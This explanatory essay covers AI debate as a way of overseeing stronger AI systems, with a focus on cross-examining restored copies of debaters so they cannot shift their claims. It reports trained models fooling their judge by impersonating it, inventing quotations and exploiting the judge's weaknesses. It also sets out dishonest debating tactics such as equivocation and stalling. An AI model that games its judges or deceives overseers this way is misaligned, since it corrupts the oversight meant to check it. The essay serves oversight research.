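# Holding AI debaters to their earlier claims through cross-examination

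## Debate between AI systems and what it means to commit to a claim

AI debate is a method for training AI systems to answer questions when their supervisors cannot check the answers unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue in front of a judge, who decides which made the better case. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI system. Training on the verdict makes the winner's way of arguing more likely in later debates and the loser's less likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

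The proposal for debate grew out of a ranking of tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and the machine learns by imitation. Few people could control a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but most can grade its attempt, and the machine can learn from the grades. Harder tasks produce answers with flaws too subtle for the grader to spot. A second system might point them out, but its objections may be unfounded, and someone has to point that out too, and so on. In a debate, two systems keep answering each other's objections until they reach a point that the judge can decide.

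### The debate game

The simplest version runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript (the question, the answers and the statements) and picks a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each tries to make its own victory as probable as possible.

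Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Each debater may choose whichever answer it expects to win with, so the game does not specifically reward arguing for a falsehood.

In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

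This debate leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers and the option of going to Hawaii. All the possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. But if both debaters are strong, each steers towards the path that is worst for its opponent, so an answer that survives has probably withstood the most dangerous objections. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a master's opening move was good, but he can learn something about it by counting the score at the end of a game between two masters.

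A debate can only be this short if the debaters stick to their claims. Suppose Alice had responded to Bob's proposal of Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues hold that Bob should then win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska and Alice has given Alaska up. The switch would be sensible between friends planning a trip, but in the debate game it would let a debater escape every refutation by changing the claim, and the judge would never get to the end of the tree. So the game has always needed a way to hold debaters to what they have said.

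### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues' proposal rests on the claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. But the same training would reward skilful lying for any kind of question or judge where the claim is false. They treat the claim as a hypothesis that experiments must test in each setting.

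The argument for debate is that a lie has to fit the facts around it. In an informal version of the game, two people argue over whether a photograph the judge cannot see shows a cat or a dog. They may say what they like, and each may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that a small patch is the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the photograph shows a dog, says the patch is a blade of grass. The honest player can point out that grass would continue above and below the patch, so the liar needs another lie to defend the first. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once people knew how to play, though they did not test this formally.

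The same authors also list several good reasons for doubt. A judge may keep his existing beliefs whatever the debaters say, or he may fail to follow the argument. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence taken together, and a debate that focuses on one piece may overlook their combined weight. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, add that better debaters should produce better verdicts only as long as they improve at refuting arguments as well as making them.

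Experiments with present-day models have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of a strong model. A single adviser arguing for one answer did not improve accuracy. AI judges gained much less. One model improved from about 85% to 90%, another fell from about 85% to 79%, and in most settings debate made no comparable difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models on coding and logic problems. In those three, the critic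 was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of simply accepting them. The paper acknowledges that five pairings are few. Neither experiment trained its debaters to win, and the central claim is chiefly about debaters trained that way.

### Training by self-play

Irving and colleagues propose training debaters through self-play, in which a system learns a game by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go and chess this way. In debate, one model argues both sides and is updated after each verdict. The opponents are therefore always about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not expose. As either side improves, the other faces a harder task. Irving and colleagues warn that the model might learn to be honest, forget how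 to catch lies because it no longer meets any, and then discover that lying wins debates again.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran such training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. One model played both a solver, which proposed a solution, and a critic, which attacked it. A smaller model, kept fixed during training, judged each solution by voting eight times, so a solver that won six votes received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team also trained a solver with no critic. That solver soon learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near that peak.

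Before the team imposed a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by sheer length. When the team weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff, routinely making up quotations from the solver's text that the judge often accepted. A written record of an opponent's claims is apparently of little use if the judge doesn't check it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a related problem in a variant of the game where one agent makes claims and another, the estimator, judges how probable they are. Training led the agents to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or to play in ways that conveyed nothing. Training may therefore not produce honest play even when honesty is the best strategy in theory.

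AI debate is mainly a proposal for training, though people often picture a live event in which two systems argue and a person learns the answer by reading the exchange. Irving and colleagues observe that once training is over, the system can state its answer without running the debate. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP that a single debate gives no particular reason to trust the winner, because the loser may simply have missed the best objection. Rewarding systems for winning over many debates is what should produce correct answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further in a blog post with the same title as the DeepMind paper. They keep only the solver's first response, and they accept that the critic may lie, provided that its attacks improve the solver's answers.

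The rules of a debate matter more when the debate is used to train a model. A trick that wins debates during training earns a reward each time, so the model learns to use it more, whereas a person who wins a single argument with a trick affects only that argument.

Debate is designed for a judge who is weaker than the debaters. If he could assess answers as well as they can, he could grade them directly without a debate. The interesting case is a future system whose work no supervisor can fully check, such as a long research plan or a large body of code. The online essay *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares direct grading of such work to paying an expert according to how good his answer looks to a non-expert. An answer that looks good usually is good when the job is small, but this is less reliable when the job is large, and the expert then earns more by being persuasive.

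Nobody can yet experiment with debaters that far ahead of people, so researchers create the gap artificially. In one common setup, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge sees only the passages they quote. Barnes had people who knew physics well debate physics problems before judges who knew little physics. Kenton and colleagues used a smaller model as the judge. These are imperfect stand-ins, because a judge who has not read a story lacks facts, while someone supervising a much more intelligent system may have every fact and still be unable to follow its reasoning.

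### Holding a speaker to a claim

A weak judge depends on what the debaters tell him, so it matters a great deal whether he can rely on them to stand by their claims. People rely on each other in the same way. For example, when a woman selling a used car tells a buyer that it has never been in an accident, she becomes answerable for that claim. The buyer can ask to see the repair records. If his mechanic finds that someone has straightened the frame, she has to explain how this fits with what she said or withdraw the claim.

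Philosophers call this responsibility assertoric commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. It also describes a family of theories that define assertion mainly by the responsibilities a speaker takes on, though they disagree about whether those responsibilities are mainly to face penalties or to answer challenges. On these theories, someone who asserts something must defend it, stay consistent with it or withdraw it. Openly withdrawing a claim is called retraction, and it ends the commitment. If the seller phones to say her brother has just told her about a collision, she may lose the sale, but she no longer has to defend her original statement.

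This works only if the claim is fixed. Suppose the seller is shown the straightened frame and explains that by "accident" she meant a collision with another vehicle, whereas this car hit a wall. If she can decide what the word meant after seeing the evidence, no evidence can count against her.

The buyer also needs a way to challenge the claim. A written statement stays fixed, but if the seller has left town and changed her number, nobody can ask her what it covers or how to reconcile it with the mechanic's report.

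There also has to be a penalty for abandoning the claim without saying so. If the seller can tell the next buyer a different story, or deny to this one that she ever made the claim, and lose nothing by it, then his questions were pointless. The penalty should fall on the silent change, because if an honest correction were penalized just as heavily, the seller would have every reason to keep defending a claim she knew was wrong.

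An experiment in the 2018 proposal gives some idea of how much it helps the honest debater when the liar must commit to a claim. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from a handful of pixels. Two debaters, both played by a search program, could see the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in all. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so that the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. When the liar had to name its false digit at the start and stick to it, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With only four pixels the difference was larger, 59.7% against 85.2%. With either number of pixels, having to commit in advance cut the liar's wins by more than half, even though it could choose whichever false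 digit suited it best.

That result comes from a toy game in which claims are easy to pin down, because the label "5" means only one thing. But a speaker who says "the car has never been in an accident" can keep revising what they meant by it, even though the words in the transcript stay the same.

Memory, reputation and the courts do much to hold people to their claims. A model in a debate has none of these, because each debate is a separate game and the model may have nothing to lose beyond the verdict. But an experimenter can do things to a model that nobody can do to a car seller. In cross-examination, for example, the experimenter saves a copy of a debater from earlier in the debate and questions it about its claim before it learns what came later. The seller also owes the buyer an answer whether or not she meant to honour her words. Can the rules of a debate bind a model in the same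 way, whatever it intends, by providing a fixed claim, a way to challenge it and a penalty for silently abandoning it?

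## How debaters avoid being held to what they said

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI had people debate in place of future AI systems and learned how hard it is to pin down a debater's claim. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe these debates in *Writeup*. The team was looking for rules that would make honesty the winning strategy for an expert arguing before a judge with no knowledge of the subject. If no rules could do that for a human physicist, finding rules that worked for a machine that knew more physics than anyone would probably be hard.

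One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, a target it adopted after an earlier approach failed. At first, the debaters exchanged free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and online workers, who tended to rush, judged the transcripts. But the verdicts were still unreliable when the team brought in very capable judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate.

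The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought and little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a big air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same as the cube melts. It stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the melted ice weighs what the cube weighed, so it exactly fills the space the cube took up below the surface. The bubble makes no difference because air weighs almost nothing, but it is easy to persuade someone that the bubble matters.

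Barnes and colleagues had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but they preferred physics because the judge has to deal with new and confusing concepts. A good question also needed a single right answer that the debaters understood rather than merely reported. A puzzle about slinkies was unsuitable because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why. Several other puzzles turned out to be flawed when someone preparing the dishonest case noticed that the wording allowed a different answer.

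### Evasion in open debate

The honest debater should be able to find the flaw in an argument and keep the debate on it until the judge sees it too, unless the argument is too large for either debater to follow. In practice, the dishonest debater often kept the debate from staying on the flaw, sometimes by ignoring the honest debater's question. The judge found it hard to track which objections the debaters had answered, and the debaters often repeated slightly different versions of their most compelling points.

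The dishonest debater could also pretend to misunderstand a question, or complain that it was too vague to answer. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. Instead of answering, her opponent asked what she meant by the density varying, whether the overall density stayed constant, and why she had given the same answer for two cases with different densities. Barnes and colleagues interpret this as playing for time and trying to take control of the debate.

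A judge would find it hard to penalize that reply, because an honest person might have written it. "Density varying" can mean more than one thing. Clarifying uses up the honest debater's space and the judge's attention, but if she refuses, she looks like the evasive one.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical analysis of the debate game, describes a related way to stall. Some misleading arguments sound plausible but take a long time to refute, so a dishonest debater can prolong the debate until the judge runs out of patience and falls back on his first impression. In one formal example, the dishonest debater raises an unlikely complication, and his opponent has to use a turn to raise an equally unlikely fact that cancels it.

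A dishonest debater could also take control of the framework, meaning how the debate breaks the problem down, and then he might not need to say anything false. With the ice cube, he might say that the bubble takes up room below the surface, that the air leaves when the ice melts, and that water can then fill that room. These claims are all correct and suggest that the water level falls, but they leave out the ice above the surface, which melts and makes up the difference. The honest debater has no false claim to point to, so she has to get the judge to look at the problem in another way. Barnes and colleagues thought debates went worse when the honest debater could only attack her opponent's case than when she built one herself, so they had both debaters present an argument at the same time and then attack each other's.

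More attentive judges would not have solved these problems. Barnes told Filan to imagine two physicists discussing a problem the listener doesn't understand at all, each saying the other has made a mistake. However closely the listener pays attention, he can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. But the debaters know which one is real, and the rules can make use of that knowledge.

The evidence for these evasions comes from the researchers' own observations, and they do not say how often each one occurred. Most of the testing was done by the team and its contractors, and Barnes argued both sides of at least one debate. In August 2020 Barnes advertised for outsiders "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest debater against trained honest ones. Models may well find similar tricks. A critic model that researchers trained in 2026 learned to approve of a solution in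 its first turn and condemn it in its last.

### Arguing about one claim at a time

To stop the evasions, the team turned to recursion, which narrows the debate, round by round, to one disputed part of an argument. Under the resulting rules, each debater states a position and two to four supporting claims in no more than 250 characters total. Each then has another 250 characters for objections to the other's argument. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until no challenged objection is left or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds. The last round should concern something very small, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

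To be safe, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. In a later version that Barnes described to Filan, a debater gives up a small part of the score to make this choice. A debater who knows where the real mistake is can accept the loss because she earns the points back when she reaches the mistake.

These rules make it much harder to change the subject, but they leave the ambiguity problem. A dishonest debater can let the debate settle on one of his claims, then choose what the claim means after seeing how his opponent attacks it.

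Recursion makes the problem worse because it separates a claim from its context. In ordinary conversation, context usually makes clear what a word refers to. In the last round of a debate, the judge has only a claim, an objection and a few short sentences supporting each. He can look back at earlier rounds, but he should focus on the last one. The debaters may also need to use a concept he doesn't know, and 250 characters is not enough to define it precisely.

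Irving and colleagues suggested that a judge might be able to check a step in an argument without understanding every word. For example, someone who has never heard of a "left adjoint" could still see that a conclusion about left adjoints follows from statements both debaters accept. But this works only if the term means the same thing each time it appears.

Barnes and colleagues give the problem a simple form. A debater who wants to establish a false conclusion, Y, makes two claims:

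1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

X can mean X1, which is true but does not support Y, or X2, which supports Y but is false. If the dishonest debater had to keep to one meaning, either his claim that X is true or his claim that X supports Y would fail. But the honest debater has to choose which claim to attack before he says what X means. If she attacks the first, he says he meant X1, and if she attacks the second, he says he meant X2. She may object to both claims, but the debate pursues only one of her objections, and his answer to that one is correct.

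This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that is easier to defend.

### Two readings of "the iceberg"

The problem came up in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. Here X is the claim that displacement increases, and Y is the claim that the water spills over.

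Invented numbers make the two readings easier to follow. Suppose the iceberg is 900 grams of ice, with a volume of about 1,000 millilitres, around a 500-millilitre bubble that lies entirely below the waterline. The iceberg displaces its own weight in water, which is 900 millilitres. The bubble accounts for 500 millilitres and the ice for the other 400. When the air escapes, water fills the hole, and the ice sinks until 900 millilitres of it are below the waterline.

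| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | Does it increase? | Would an increase raise the water level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | 400 ml | 900 ml | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and any air inside it | 900 ml | 900 ml | No | Yes |

The water level does not change, so the argument is wrong. The honest debater could say that the iceberg's displacement has not increased, because the total is still 900 millilitres. Her opponent would then answer that he was talking about the ice, and there is clearly more ice under water than before. She could instead accept the increase but deny that it makes the water spill over, because water has filled the hole that the air left. He would then say that he meant the whole iceberg, including the air, and that if a floating object pushes aside more water, the water must rise. Either reply sounds reasonable to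 a judge who looks at only one of the two claims.

Other terms besides "the iceberg" are loose too. The displacement "due to" the ice could be the volume of ice below the waterline or all the water that the ice pushes aside because of its weight. Even "weight" has two meanings that differ very slightly, because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. Barnes and colleagues note that volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas, and they expect more trouble with less familiar ones. Everyday words can also cause trouble. In one of their examples, about counting primes, the answer depends on which endpoints "between 5 and 10" includes.

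Ambiguity seems to decide debates more often in some subjects than in others. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science-fiction stories. The judge knew the stories only from quoted passages, which the software marked as genuine, and could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who was wrong half the time. The researchers then examined the roughly 25 wrong verdicts. In 46% of them the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 21% had not responded to the other side. Only 8%, about two debates, involved a question that depended on slight differences in meaning.

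The two projects differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but their different subject matter could explain much of this. When two people disagree about what a character did, one of them can often quote a sentence that settles it. No such sentence exists for the iceberg, and the debaters have to develop the concepts they are arguing about during the debate.

### Why the obvious remedies fall short

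The honest debater could ask her opponent what he means before she attacks. This would work if X had only two readings and he gave a straight answer, because she would then know which of his claims was false. But he may not give a straight answer, and any answer contains more words that he can interpret later. If he says he means "the displacement due to the ice", she has to ask which kind of displacement. She would have to question every other doubtful term in the same way, since she can't tell in advance which one he will exploit. The judge has limited time to read all these questions and answers. If the space runs out while a term still has two readings, her opponent can choose between them as he could at the start.

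Alternatively, she could let him choose a reading and then explain to the judge that it doesn't fit the rest of his argument. In the iceberg debate, she would say that he first needed the total displacement to increase and is now defending only an increase in the ice's displacement. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations might sometimes work, but not reliably. The sentence they suggest takes up about 220 of the 250 characters that the rules allow her for objections. The judge also has to compare two rounds and keep the two readings apart, when recursion was supposed to leave him with one small question. And her opponent can reply that she has misunderstood the earlier round, which gives the judge another dispute about meaning to settle.

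A stricter judge who ruled against anyone who said something ambiguous would also penalize the honest debater. She will inevitably say ambiguous things, because she has the same few characters to describe the same difficult concepts. The rule would also reward complaints about vagueness. The debater who asked what "density varying" meant would have a good chance of winning immediately.

Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to punish every exposed lie as heavily as possible, for a similar reason. Their honest debaters sometimes said false things by mistake, and at least one lied on purpose, thinking it would help. If a false statement does not reliably identify the dishonest debater, an unclear one is even weaker evidence.

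Barnes told Filan that she had also considered having the debaters list, before the debate, every claim they might want to use, and limiting them to that list. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the liar could commit itself by naming a single digit. But an argument about physics can go in so many directions that nobody could list everything it might require, especially when an opponent is looking for a question the list does not cover. The honest debater needs only a few of those answers, but her opponent must give them before he knows which of his claims she will attack.

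## Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent, step by step

A restored copy of the dishonest debater can give those answers one at a time, when the honest debater needs them. Barnes told Filan that the idea came from a conversation between Christiano and Chelsea Voss, who had once worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Voss suggested asking an earlier version of the debater, which had no information about what had happened since.

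Restoring a language model debater to an earlier point is easy, because the model writes each message from its context, the text it receives, and has no other memory of the debate. The experimenter runs the same model again on the context it had at that point and adds the question.

### The rules

Barnes and colleagues make cross-examination a move that either debater can choose instead of an argument. It works as follows.

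1. The examiner picks an earlier claim, an objection, or an answer from a previous cross-examination.
2. She writes a question about it in at most 200 characters.
3. The experimenter makes a copy of the debater who wrote the passage, as that debater was directly after writing it.
4. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
5. The examiner may repeat the question a moderate number of times, for example ten.
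6. She chooses which exchange to show the judge. The transcript records the question, the answer and the name of the debater who gave it.

The timing in step 3 matters because the copy has already made the claim and can't take it back, but has not yet seen any objection to it. Repeating the question is useful because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same copy may answer differently on another run. The risk in choosing among ten answers is that even an honest debater may word one badly.

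The examiner can also follow up by asking about an earlier answer. If a reply is vague, she can question the copy that gave it, which has a record of the exchange so far, or go back to the original claim and start again with a copy that has no record of the exchange.

The judge sees only what the examiner decides to show, so the rest of the questioning takes up none of his time. A full exchange can still run to 400 characters, more than the rules allow for a whole argument. Barnes and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether an exchange she shows replaces her argument. It does in their detailed rules, but their informal outline lets her quote it as part of an argument.

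Barnes told Filan that, under these rules, a debater's statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant if asked right after writing it. In the used car example, this would be like calling the seller on the afternoon she wrote her advertisement and asking whether hitting a wall counts as an accident, before anyone had shown her the straightened frame.

The definition does not cover the question under debate, because neither debater wrote that question. One of the team, replying to a reader's comment, was less sure how to fix the question's meaning, and wondered whether it could depend on things the asker did not know. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that the team later used a "question-definer" for its physics puzzles. This person knew no more physics than the judge, and ruled on what a puzzle's wording meant without seeing the debate or the answer.

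### Why neither answer helps the dishonest debater

In the earlier argument from X to Y, X has a true reading that doesn't support Y and a false reading that does. The honest debater now asks a copy of her opponent what X means before she objects. If the copy gives the true reading, she attacks the step from X to Y, and if it gives the false one, she attacks X.

The opponent benefits from giving whichever reading suits the part under attack, but the copy has to answer without information about which part that will be. Barnes told Filan that the copy can only settle on one reading or answer at random. If it answers at random, repeating the question a few times should produce two contradictory answers, which the honest debater can show to the judge. If the copy gives one reading and the opponent later defends the other, the honest debater can show the judge that contradiction too.

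She can quote his own account of what he meant, so she no longer has to explain in her own words that he has changed his position.

The honest debater does best to question an earlier copy of her opponent before she objects. If she waits until the debate has moved to one of his claims, the copy's answer may still expose a change of meaning, but she can no longer use it to choose the weaker claim. Barnes expected that she would often know the answer without asking, because both debaters run on the same model and each should be able to predict the other. Asking first is safer because it doesn't depend on her predicting him correctly.

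The method so far deals with a word that one question can clear up. Barnes and colleagues hope that it extends to concepts that would take many questions, though they call their argument for this "hand-wavy". The dishonest debater has to behave as if he had worked out every detail of his case when he first made it, because a copy from that moment may be asked about any of them. If he has worked them out, the case contains a definite flaw for the honest debater to find. If he hasn't, the copies should eventually contradict each other. The argument assumes that she can find the flaw once the details are fixed, but she can't always do that in a large case.

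The honest debater can also ask a copy of her opponent about a claim she expects to need. If the copy agrees, the judge can take the claim as common ground. Another use of cross-examination is to make her opponent take a position on something he has avoided discussing.

### When the copy will not answer

A copy may also refuse to choose. When she asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air inside it, the copy might say that neither description is right. She can then rephrase the question and put it to a fresh copy without the judge seeing, which she couldn't do in open debate. If the refusals continue, she shows the judge one as evidence that her opponent is being evasive.

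Barnes and colleagues add that a debater can't make an argument without asserting something specific. Suppose a debater asks a copy of her opponent whether C is true, and the copy says that C is badly framed and is neither true nor false. If her opponent later uses C in his argument, she can show the judge that answer. Refusing to affirm C therefore helps him only if his argument doesn't need it.

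This reply works as long as the judge recognises C when it comes back. A clever debater would probably reword the sentence he had refused to endorse, and the judge would then have to decide whether the two versions mean the same thing. Cross-examination was meant to spare the judge that kind of dispute. The honest debater could question a copy about the new wording too, but each extra step takes her further from the flaw.

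An honest debater should also sometimes refuse to answer. If a question assumes something false, she should reject the assumption, and a judge who treated every refusal as an evasion would penalize her for it. Barnes and colleagues accept that some dishonest strategy may defeat cross-examination, "likely involving some amount of evasion and inconsistency".

### Counting the primes up to 10

The clearest example involves counting primes, which are whole numbers greater than 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater says there are nine, and the debate narrows to his claim that five of them are 10 or less. Only four primes are in that range: 2, 3, 5 and 7. He gets five by saying there are three primes "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10".

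Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater can answer every objection. If the honest debater disputes his count of three, he lists 2, 3 and 5, and if she disputes his count of two, he lists 5 and 7. If she says that he has counted 5 twice, he replies that numbers "between 5 and 10" are greater than 5. Each reply seems reasonable to someone who looks at only that part of the argument.

So before objecting, she asks a copy of him to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. If he uses "between" the same way for both ranges, he has four possible definitions.

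| Endpoints that "between" includes | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What she can attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | Adding the counts, because 5 is in both |
| Only the upper one | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The claim that the upper range has two |
| Only the lower one | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The claim that the lower range has three |
| Neither | 2, 3 | 7 | Both counts |

In Barnes and colleagues' example, the copy answers that the range runs from 5 to 10, excluding 5 but including 10. The two ranges then meet with no gap or overlap, so the addition is sound, but 7 is the only prime in the upper range. The honest debater objects that this range contains one prime, not two, and the debate moves to that objection. The judge now only has to find the primes among 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and can do this without following the rest of the argument.

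If the copy had included 5 in the upper range, she would have attacked the addition instead of the count of two. Defining "between" differently for each range wouldn't help him either. He needs 5 to get three primes in the lower range and again to get two in the upper range, so he would be counting it twice.

Suppose instead that the copy says the range starts above 5, and he later defends his count of two by listing 5 and 7. She can then quote that one short answer against his list, and the judge can see at once that they conflict.

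This example is easier than the cases cross-examination is meant for. In a real debate about primes, she could object that "between" is unclear, and any judge would understand. The terms in the iceberg example, though, needed more explanation than the judge had time to read.

### Erasing the opponent's memory

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) later described cross-examination in different terms. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from very capable AI systems, and debate is a large part of those plans. In this version, a debater can at any point erase its opponent's memory of the current context of the debate and ask directly whether some proposition is true or false. The answer goes back into the main debate, and the rules penalize the opponent for contradicting it.

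They present this as a remedy for "path-dependent lying", in which a dishonest debater could call a proposition true if the debate went one way and false if it went another. Without its memory, the debater can't tell which way the debate went, so it needs an answer that works for both.

The 2020 rules let the examiner ask what a claim meant, whereas Shah and colleagues have her ask whether a proposition is true. The difference matters when the wording is ambiguous. If she asks the dishonest debater whether there are two primes between 5 and 10, he says yes, but this doesn't help her because "between" is still unclear. She has to ask whether 5 itself is between 5 and 10. A "yes" means that he has counted it twice or that his lower range has only two primes, and a "no" leaves his upper range with one. True-or-false questions can therefore settle a meaning, but she has to know in advance which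 readings he might choose. An open question can reveal a reading she had not thought of. But a judge can recognise a contradiction between "true" and "false" much more easily than one between two sentences of explanation.

How much the copy forgets also matters. Under the 2020 rules, the copy remembers everything up to the claim in question, including what the debaters had already said about it. Shah and colleagues, in their short description, don't specify how far back to go. If the copy forgot the entire debate, the examiner would have to include the claim in the question, with enough context for the copy to understand it.

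Other versions change who asks the questions and who sees the answers. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), one debater questions a copy of the other from two moves earlier, and the judge sees the answers. The proposal would also give the debaters transparency tools, which are methods for examining a model's internal workings, so they could inspect the earlier copy as well as question it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical paper, the judge can question the copies too.

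### Cross-examination in competitive debating

Student debaters have long cross-examined each other under rules that show what the restored copy adds. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, an online essay from May 2026 by a former competitor, describes the American format called policy debate. Two teams of two argue for and against a proposal. Each speaker first gives a constructive speech, which sets out arguments and lasts eight minutes in high schools, and then answers an opponent's questions for three minutes. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in the later speeches, called rebuttals.

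A good cross-examination question sets up an argument for later in the round, according to AUDL's *Introducing Policy Debate*, a curriculum for students. Finding out what the speaker meant is only a small part of cross-examination, and the curriculum teaches that asking "What does your plan do?" will not help anyone win. *Cross-Examination*, a textbook chapter, gives an example from a debate about values. One speaker had chosen Kantian justice as his standard and said that it led to a better society. His opponent asked whether he had chosen it because it made people more satisfied, and he agreed. In her next speech she pointed out that satisfying people is a utilitarian aim, and he spent the rest of the debate defending his case under a standard he had not prepared for.

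That question worked because he did not see where it was leading. A more experienced witness would have, and coaches train debaters to be that kind of witness. NLSDU's *Debater's Guide to Cross-Examination Debating*, a handbook from Newfoundland and Labrador, tells them to answer at once without damaging their own case or helping their opponents, and to hide any harmful admission by acting indifferent. A human witness remembers the whole debate and can fit each answer to it. He also remembers the questions, and before his next speech he can prepare for the attack they suggest.

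A restored copy may be just as skilful as the current debater, but it has less information because it has no access to anything said after the claim. The current debater also has no record of what the examiner asked the copy.

Policy debate does resemble the 2020 rules in that the questions come right after the speech, before the other side has replied, so the witness can't be sure which of his points they will attack. But the examiner has three minutes to ask everything she might need to know about an eight-minute speech, and she can't go back if she thinks of a better question during the rebuttals. With restored copies, she can return to that moment whenever she likes.

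The essay recommends human formats as models for AI debate, but some former debaters who replied to it were doubtful. One, who now works on AI debate, pointed out that human debaters have to make their entire argument in the constructive speeches, while AI debate is meant for arguments too large to state in full. A policy debater therefore cross-examines a case that has already been presented, but in a recursive debate most of the case is still unstated, so the examiner needs to be able to ask about parts of it as they come up.

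### How well it works in practice

There is very little direct evidence that cross-examination helps. Barnes and colleagues say that it "seems to help in practice" and that it looked promising in several examples. They do not report how often honest debaters won with it, or compare debates with and without it. They also had to use substitutes for the real procedure because they could not copy their human debaters.

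Later accounts are more confident but give no more data. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano listed ambiguity among the problems they had met and cross-examination as its solution. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team thought it had "just fixed" ambiguity by changing the rules. But she also said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work with human debaters, which had involved a lot of fiddling around. The team's belief that the problem had gone away is some evidence, because the team had watched ambiguity ruin debates. But it is still only an opinion, and by then the team was focusing mostly on arguments with flaws that nobody could locate.

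In August 2020, Barnes asked for outsiders to play the dishonest debater in a harder test. The plan was to start with a few people and, if they found no weakness in the rules, recruit more or offer prizes for dishonest wins. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. The announcement came before any results, and the December update gives no success rates for cross-examination either.

Shah and colleagues review experiments on debate up to 2024, with both human and AI debaters, and do not describe any of them as using cross-examination. A search of papers from 2023 onwards found no trials with restored copies, human or model, but the search was narrow and one may exist. The 2026 essay's author, who came across the OpenAI work only after publishing, thought it would be interesting to revisit it with today's models. Two people who had run experiments on AI debate joined the discussion,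 and neither mentioned such a trial.

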